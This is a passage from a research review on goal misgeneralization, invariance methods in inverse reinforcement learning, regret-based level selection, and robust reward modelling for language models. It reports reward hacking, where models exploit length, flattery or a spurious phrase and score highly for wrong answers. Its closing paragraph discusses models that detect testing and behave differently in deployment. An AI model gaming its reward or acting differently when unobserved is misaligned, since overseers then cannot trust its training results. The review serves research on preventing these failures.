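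In a second grid, five groups travelled from left to right by different routes, and the penalty recovered a reward that increased towards the right. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe this as the experts' shared intent. But if the experts had wanted a coin that was always at the right-hand end, moving right would have been just as invariant across them. Comparing experts therefore can't expose a proxy that all the demonstrations share, though it can expose a personal habit.

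For larger problems, the method trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the experts' moves from a learning agent's, and uses the discriminator's output as the reward. The target variable is whether a move came from an expert. The method applies the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's errors on each group.

The main experiments used five simulated walking or running robots, with ten demonstrations for each. To make the demonstrations diverse, the researchers added random noise to an expert policy's actions at about 30 percent of time steps. After learning a reward, they changed the ground friction or the robot's body mass, joint range or motor range, and trained a policy from scratch on the learned reward. They scored this policy by the true reward.

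They did this with three existing algorithms, AIRL, GAIL and MEIRL. Each ran without a penalty, with a Lipschitz penalty that makes the learned reward smoother, and with the invariance penalty. These are the average scores for AIRL after a change in body mass:

| Robot | No penalty | Lipschitz penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
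| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

Across the three algorithms, the invariance penalty gave the highest average score in 14 of 15 comparisons, all except AIRL on Hopper. Some gains were large, such as MEIRL's rise on Humanoid from 56 without a penalty to 3,100. Others were small compared with the variation between runs, and each result came from only five runs. The penalty made no significant difference during the original training, so its benefit appeared only when the physics changed.

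The researchers tried five strengths for the invariance penalty and three for the Lipschitz penalty, and reported the best result for each robot. They say the method's main limitation is that it needs this tuning. An observer who didn't know the true reward would have no scores to tune with, much like a trainer using IRM without test data.

These results show that the learned rewards are useful for training, but they are weaker evidence of what the experts were pursuing. The experts for each robot were noisy copies of a trained policy, so they had the same goal, and they all acted under the same physics. Such demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards like the place, button and travel rewards, so any preference among them has to come from the form of the model or the penalty.

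### Why two environments can be enough

IRM may need more environments than there are unstable features, while the rank condition often needs only two, however many states there are. In IRM's linear theory, the learner has no model of how the unstable features arise, and each environment contributes one equation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the entropy weight and the agent's policy in every state, so comparing two environments gives one equation for every combination of state and action. A grid with 100 squares and 4 actions gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values of v.

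This comparison is slightly too favourable to inverse reinforcement learning, because an observer needs a lot of data to learn a policy in every state, and an agent that sees the world as pixels has an enormous number of states. However, if the agent is a neural network, the observer can read its action probabilities directly instead of waiting for each state to recur.

### When the assumptions are wrong

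An observer can use the right equations with a wrong assumption and get a precise but false answer. Suppose the agent with the place reward has a discount factor of 0.5 throughout, but the observer believes it was 0.9 the second time. The agent goes to the coin 80 percent of the time on both occasions. Of all the rewards that explain the first policy, only the button reward predicts this, so the observer concludes that the agent likes pressing certain buttons. The observer would then expect it to prefer the wall once someone swaps the buttons, when in fact it would still prefer the coin. (The examples of wrong assumptions are inferences from the formulas, not results from the papers.)

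The observer can sometimes detect a wrong assumption because no reward fits both policies, a case that Cao and colleagues' theorem explicitly allows for. With two squares and two buttons, though, there is only one more equation than the observer needs, and the wrong discount factor happens to satisfy it.

The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best policy for each environment, but a trained network that has stopped learning may not. Suppose someone swaps the buttons without any visible sign. The network presses the same buttons as before, and only 20 percent of its presses lead to the coin. The button reward is again the only one that fits this behaviour, even if the network learned it from the place reward. Whenever a policy is identical in two environments that satisfy the rank condition, the recovered reward is λ log π(a|s) plus a constant, so the agent appears to value whatever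 it does, and the reward adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

The observer therefore needs changes that the agent can detect and respond to, such as visible walls in a maze. Even then, a method that assumes the agent plans well will treat its mistakes as preferences. If an agent wants the coin but gets lost in an unfamiliar maze, the recovered reward could favour the dead end where it got stuck.

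If the observer doesn't know λ, they can't determine even the sign of the reward. Doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer can learn the reward only relative to the amount of randomness. Reversing the sign of both also leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that seeks the coin and makes some mistakes acts exactly like one that assigns the coin a negative reward and tries to get the lowest reward possible. No new environment can distinguish the two, so the observer has to assume that the agent is trying to get a high reward.

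Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the idealized model. The results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus, but it is an open question whether this makes the model flexible enough to capture real behaviour. The observer would also need to know which function to use.

Language models raise a further difficulty, which neither paper discusses. If the state is the text so far and an action adds the next word, the transition rule is the same in every conversation, and the observer can't change it. Variation would have to come from how users and software tools reply, and the observer would then need to know how the model predicts they will reply.

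The formula gives the reward directly if the observer knows both the policy and v. Agents like those in CoinRun have a component that estimates future reward, which an observer could try to use as v. But Langosco and colleagues found that this component can disagree with the one that chooses actions, so combining the two in the formula would yield a reward that might not describe either of them.

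## What this implies for training agents in many environments

A trainer with many environments can pool them and train as usual, penalize rules that work differently in different environments, or search for environments where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour. Most of the evidence about agents' goals comes from pooling and searching. Penalties matter more for the reward models used to train language models.

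### Pooling environments

Langosco and colleagues found that variety in the training levels helps only if it is the right kind. A program generated CoinRun levels with different layouts and obstacles. This variety was enough for agents to learn to get through unfamiliar levels, but not to learn to pursue the coin.

The researchers then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels for each successive agent. They tested these agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often an agent reached the end without the coin. This happened much less often when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the smallest share they tried above zero, and became rarer still as the share grew. They counted runs in which an agent died or got stuck separately, to avoid confusing a lack of skill with a mistaken goal.

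For comparison, they calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some weak influence on them.

The keys-and-chests game from Langosco and colleagues shows how an agent can learn to pursue a step towards the goal. Each chest the agent opened earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although this only delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the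 agent came across them more often than it earned rewards. Training levels with spare keys would have penalized collecting keys the agent didn't need.

Sometimes an agent only needs more time in the same environment. In a game that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which each destroy one monster on contact. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

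One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

The short episodes already contained enough information to work out the reward, since apples earned points and shields never did. In principle, ICP with reward as the target could have identified apples and collisions as the causes, though this is an inference, as nobody has tried it. But the agent was learning what to do, and collecting shields was nearly always sensible in the situations it encountered. Knowing what causes the reward is therefore not enough to give an agent the intended goal.

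An agent's own progress can also create a new situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every tree and earned very little for a long time before it learned to chop more slowly. When the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the trees died out for good. A trainer who varied only the starting conditions could miss such a situation, because only a skilled agent can bring it about.

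If the reward is noiseless, theory supports pooling environments that separate the intended goal from every plausible proxy, because then only pursuing the intended goal earns the maximum reward in all of them. The number of these environments an agent needs depends on what its learning algorithm learns easily, and the theory gives no general figure for it.

### Why rare levels may have too little effect

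Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse what happens when separating levels are rare. In their setting, a level θ fixes everything about the game except the goal. V(π; θ) is the expected total discounted reward of a policy π in that level under the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible V. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

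Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average V over the training levels, but training time is limited, so it usually finds a policy that is only close to the best. Suppose V is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training could return any policy whose average is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there.

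The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α is 1 percent, ε is 0.02, β is 95 percent and C is 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.76 in deployment. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous environments, the proof shows only that the failure is possible.

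### Searching for levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning that it does much worse than it could have done:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that runs past a moved coin has high regret in that level, even if such levels are rare. *Minimax expected regret* training uses an adversary, a program that selects levels, to pick the worst mix of levels for each policy, and aims to find the policy with the lowest expected regret on its worst mix.

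Their second theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any α, even zero. The policy can depend on the level, so in principle a single policy could be optimal in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. An approximate solution therefore has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mix of levels. The adversary could have picked the deployment mix, so the regret there is also at most ε. If the agent can't observe everything about the level, the minimum may be above zero, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

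The trainer doesn't need to know what the proxy is, but the guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it requires a correct reward in all of them.

The adversary has to choose levels where the agent's regret is high, rather than levels where its reward is low. An adversary that minimizes reward could pick impossible levels, where no agent can earn anything and there is nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training against a reward-minimizing adversary permits goal misgeneralization, and in their experiments this training didn't produce agents that were competent in any levels.

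This approach only changes how often each level appears in training, whereas IRM looks for stable relations. Reweighting failed in Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, but it can work here because the reward is correct, so an agent pursuing a proxy can't earn more in any level than one pursuing the intended goal.

### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in most levels and ten keys and three chests in the rest. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also ran 0 and 100 percent. The main test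 used distinguishing levels. They also tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels and measured how well the agents pursued the proxy, to check that low scores reflected a mistaken goal and not a lack of skill.

They compared three ways of choosing the training levels:

- *Domain randomization* draws levels at random from the pool.
- *Prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on those.
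- *ACCEL* also makes new levels by editing stored ones, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The researchers either estimated it as the highest return achieved in that level so far or calculated it exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only in simple games.

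Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other tasks. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels, and all of them succeeded in the corner game at 1 percent. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every non-zero share, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

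ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests when it had to estimate regret. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels of that game, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The estimate of the best possible return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary can skip the levels the agent needs. More flexible editing seemed to make this problem worse.

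The methods in the main experiments couldn't create distinguishing levels if the pool contained none. In an additional experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits put the cheese anywhere in the maze or change the balance of keys and chests. This prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original pool had no distinguishing levels. But someone had to include the cheese's position among the things the edits could change, which is much the same problem as listing the right candidates for ICP.

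Agents with good average results could still fail in particular levels. The researchers made 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and some trained agents failed to get the cheese in certain positions. Training with the regret-based methods also took about twice as long, because they had to try out levels before choosing them.

A language model can help with the search. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents to find cheese in or near the upper right corner of a maze. After two thirds of the training, they gave 300 recorded runs to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80 percent of queries, the response noted that the runs did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The responses also included a suggestion to vary the position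 of the cheese.

The researchers assumed that the trainer couldn't train the agent in the new mazes. They let the agent act there, asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a model to predict its preferences. This model supplied the reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes. The researchers tested ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear. The method improved results in random mazes for seven sizes and made no difference for the other three.

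One of those three was the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner. You would expect this from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis, because in those mazes even a perfect reward is the same for going to the corner as for going to the cheese. GPT-4 Turbo found the right environments, but the agent never trained in them.

### Keeping several reward hypotheses

Minimax regret needs a correct reward in the separating levels, and a trainer may not have one. The ACE algorithm needs only images from those levels. Armstrong and colleagues used it to propose two reward functions for CoinRun, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

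Armstrong and colleagues also describe DivDis, which is based on a similar idea. It trains one network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled data. A penalty discourages the outputs from making related predictions on a second, unlabelled set. In CoinRun, a coin detector and a wall detector would agree about every original level but could disagree once the coin moves. Unlabelled levels can thus be enough to find both candidates, but not to determine which is correct.

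After a person picked the coin hypothesis, the ACE agent trained with it as the reward for 100,000 more steps in levels with randomly placed coins. It then turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. It also went straight to a coin near some monsters, while the standard agent stayed on the left of the level.

This approach suits cases where several goals have a stable relation to reward, because a set of hypotheses reveals an ambiguity that IRM would hide. But the set has to include the intended goal. If the two hypotheses had been "go to the wall" and "go as far right as possible", the person should have rejected both. With ACE, an agent can instead maximize the average of the hypotheses so that nobody has to choose, but this makes sense only if it can do reasonably well on all of them. The theory doesn't determine how many hypotheses to keep,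 or what to do when they conflict and nobody is available to choose.

### Penalizing differences in learned rewards

Invariance penalties are most relevant when the reward is noisy, as it often is for language models. Developers commonly train these using a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers from human comparisons. The usual assumption is that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

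where r is the score. Preferred answers are often longer or more flattering, so the reward model may learn to score length or flattery. The language model then learns to produce more of whatever scores well.

Applying IRM's theory would mean collecting comparisons from several sources in which these cues relate differently to people's preferences. A penalty could then discourage a reward model from relying on cues whose relation to preferences changes between sources. The theory doesn't determine which sources to collect, how to divide unlabelled data or how strong the penalty should be. IRMv1 is also unreliable in practice, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) confirms.

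*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies the idea of environments to reward models that score answers about images as well as text. Its environments are data sets that differ in how people or programs annotated the answers and which models wrote them, and it assumes that some representation predicts the preferred answer consistently in all of them. However, it trains on one environment at a time and tests on the others. This measures how well a reward model generalizes, but the model can't learn from the differences between environments.

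Several other methods seek invariance by specifying which cues the reward should ignore. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats changes in length or tone as operations that should not affect the reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) requires the features behind the reward to be independent of the unwanted cue. Ideally, changing only an answer's length would not change its score, but it is very hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else. Independence is easier to enforce, though the paper notes that it is necessary but not sufficient for this ideal. Enforcing it could also remove useful information if better answers do tend to be longer.

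*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a second environment differently. It trains a reward model to form similar internal representations of answers from a labelled domain and an unlabelled one, so that preferences learned in the first can carry over to the second. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that the general strategy, matching the distributions of representations across environments, can discard a true cause whose own distribution changes.

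In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) list the causes of quality instead of the cues to ignore. They assume that the relation between qualities such as factual accuracy and the true reward would stay the same with different writers and raters, while correlations with length or format might change. This is an invariance assumption, but their method, Crome, generates its own variations instead of collecting data from different environments.

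Crome uses a language model to name the relevant qualities and to rewrite answers so that one quality gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Rewriting may also change other things, such as length, so Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer addresses that question, so the reward model learns not to favour one for its style. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 percent. It also helped when researchers used the reward model to pick the best of many answers. Crome doesn't need a list of bad cues, but its success depends on the language model naming the right qualities.

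Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without either list. Their method, CausalRM, divides a network's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part can affect the score. A penalty limits how much information that part carries, and another component of the network checks that the two parts together still describe the answer. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training removes from that part any information that helps the predictor.

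This objective does not itself identify causes. If people in the training data usually prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their preferences. Training would then tend to remove length from the non-causal part, which could push it into the causal part, where it can affect the score. This problem arises with a single data set, and IRM uses several environments to solve it.

Even so, CausalRM did well in a direct test. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30 percent of both, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. Compared with training and testing without the phrase, this lowered accuracy on familiar types of dialogue by 11.4 points for a standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and only 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier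 method that limits information but doesn't divide it, so limiting information may account for much of the benefit.

They also used the reward models to train a language model to solve mathematics problems. These are the average results on the types of problem used in training:

| Reward model | Correct choices between two solutions | Correct answers after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
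| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Before this training, the language model got 66.9 percent of the answers right. InfoRM was almost as good as the standard reward model at choosing between solutions, but training with it made the language model much worse, because the language model learned to get high scores for wrong answers. A reward model's accuracy on recorded comparisons is thus a poor guide to what a language model will learn from it.

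### When one cue replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study why removing a cue can go wrong. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the answer. Without the penalty, training left the model's confidence and accuracy about where they had started. With the strongest penalty, the results were as follows:

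| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a trainer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked.

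The usual training objective rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Its solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

where β sets the strength of that second penalty. Suppose that length and stated confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, each with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. Let β = 1. By this formula, subtracting 0.4 times the length from the score lowers the average length by 0.4 and raises the average confidence by 0.2. If the two were uncorrelated, confidence wouldn't change. (The numbers are invented.) The side effect depends on the starting model, so testing the reward model by itself can't reveal it.

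Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and every score on a fixed test set are identical. After training, the correction works for the first model and works with side effects for the second. The third comes to rely on a different cue, and the fourth is overcorrected, which lowers the true reward. No score calculated on the test set could distinguish these outcomes, even if it included the true reward of every answer in the set.

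A trainer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other cues in answers from models trained with and without the correction. But the trainer can measure only the cues on a list, and the model could have come to rely on one that isn't listed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported all the evidence needed to confirm success.

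For invariance methods, this means a reward model could be stable across every set of recorded answers and still fail once a language model is trained against it. Training creates a new environment, much as the tree-chopping agent did by becoming skilled. A trainer therefore needs to test the reward model on answers from the trained language model and, if possible, add comparisons of those answers to the reward model's training data.

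### Language models in new settings

Language models can also learn a goal that fits every example they are given but leads to mistakes on new inputs. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of how to evaluate an expression such as "x + y − 3" by asking the user for the unknown values. Each example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering, a rule that fitted all ten examples. An example with no unknowns would have distinguished this rule from the intended one.

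Training on more varied tasks can improve a language model's abilities without settling what goal it has learned. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on mathematics, conversation and mixtures of tasks. Training on open-ended conversation with a reward model also brought large gains in reasoning and coding, while training with automatically checked answers improved conversation much less. These results concern ability, so to learn about goals a trainer would also need tasks where a capable model could pursue either the intended goal or a proxy, such as pleasing the user or passing an automatic check without doing the work.

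Recent language models often recognize when they are being tested, and a model that can distinguish training from deployment may behave consistently across training environments but differently in deployment. If every training environment contains a sign that "this is training", neither pooling the environments nor penalizing differences between them can reveal that the model relies on that sign. Minimax regret has the same limit if the adversary can't build a level without the sign. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear classifier that follows the right rule near the training data and another rule elsewhere, yet satisfies IRMv1 almost perfectly. A trainer could make some training environments look as much like deployment as possible, but would have to guess which differences the model can detect.
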